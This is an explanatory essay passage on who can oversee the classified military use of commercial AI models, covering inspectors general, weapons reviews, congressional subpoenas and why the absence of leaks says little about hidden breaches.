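The deposition shows that Sutskever, a senior insider, prepared the case for removing the chief executive, and that the timing depended on who sat on the board. It also shows that part of the directors' evidence was thin. Sutskever was recalling events from two years before and still had a financial interest in OpenAI, so the memo is the better source for what the directors read. He had sent it using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak.

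### Overseers who can examine classified use

METR can't see customer data at Anthropic, but some government bodies can examine a military customer directly. The Department of War's inspector general can read contracts, demand records and interview personnel, including on classified programmes. An inspector with the right clearance could check an intelligence unit's prompts against its legal authority, which neither OpenAI's classifiers nor an outside evaluator could do.

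The inspector general works inside the department being checked. The law gives the office some independence, but the Secretary can block an investigation that touches operational plans or intelligence if he decides national security requires it. He must then explain the decision to Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Department's inspector general along with more than a dozen others. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors general.

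The Defense Department's inspector general has still investigated the department's own Secretary. In December 2025 the office reported on Pete Hegseth's use of Signal to share details of air strikes in Yemen. Hegseth declined an interview, and the app had deleted some of the messages. Despite their legal powers, the investigators had to rely on a transcript that The Atlantic had published after its editor was accidentally added to the chat.

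A 2020 audit by the inspector general found that some defence offices and contractors did not consistently protect AI data. The inspector general also published a 2022 review of contract management in Project Maven, a programme that uses AI to analyse surveillance imagery. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, reported in 2023 that the Department lacked department-wide guidance for buying AI. All three reports predate the 2026 agreements for classified use of commercial models, so they can't show whether anyone has kept to those agreements.

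Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, and military lawyers review whether new weapons are lawful. These reviewers can see classified test results and plans for a weapon's use. But a language model that ranks targets for an officer may not count as an autonomous weapon, in which case the senior review doesn't apply. The Pentagon can also waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

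The reviewers are not independent of the customer either. Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, is one of the three officials who approve development, as under secretary for research and engineering. The Department doesn't normally publish the reviews. A separate testing office reports to Congress on major weapons and publishes some of its findings, but Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025. A commercial model bought as a service may also never be added to the list of programs it oversees.

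Congressional committees are independent of the Department and can subpoena documents and hear classified testimony in private. But their oversight depends on party politics, because the minority party usually can't issue subpoenas. Senator Elizabeth Warren was in the minority when she asked about the AI contracts in July. Democrats won both chambers in November, and their planned oversight includes AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools, according to Lau and colleagues.

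On 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to consult his administration before answering congressional inquiries and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Companies that disobey could lose their contracts and future federal work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). Executive privilege protects the confidentiality of White House deliberations, so it seems unlikely to cover a server log or an invoice. But a developer may wait for a court to decide rather than risk its contracts, so if it says that it cannot answer Congress, it may only be unwilling to take that risk.

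### Why silence proves little

Suppose everyone who knows of a breach has a 5% chance of telling an outsider, independently of the others. A leak is then almost certain if 200 people know about an improper commercial launch, but only about 19% likely if four cleared engineers know about a forbidden military use. An outsider who initially put the chance of such a military use at 30% should lower that estimate to about 26% after hearing nothing.

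If fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance of speaking to 2%, the chance that at least one of the four engineers leaks is about 8%, and silence lowers the outsider's estimate only to about 28%. Colleagues also don't decide independently. They discuss the risk and watch what happens to the first person who speaks, so even a large group can stay quiet.

Lawsuits leave a similar gap because they require a dispute. Anthropic's lack of control over Claude became public because the company and the Department went to court. If a developer and a military customer quietly agreed to ignore a published restriction, neither would have a reason to sue, and both would want to keep the records secret.

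Developers are also hard to compare because the evidence about them is uneven. Outsiders know far more about disputes inside OpenAI than about decisions at xAI or Google DeepMind, partly because OpenAI's staff have spoken publicly and a co-founder sued the company. A company with fewer leaks may be better run, or its employees may have more to lose by talking.
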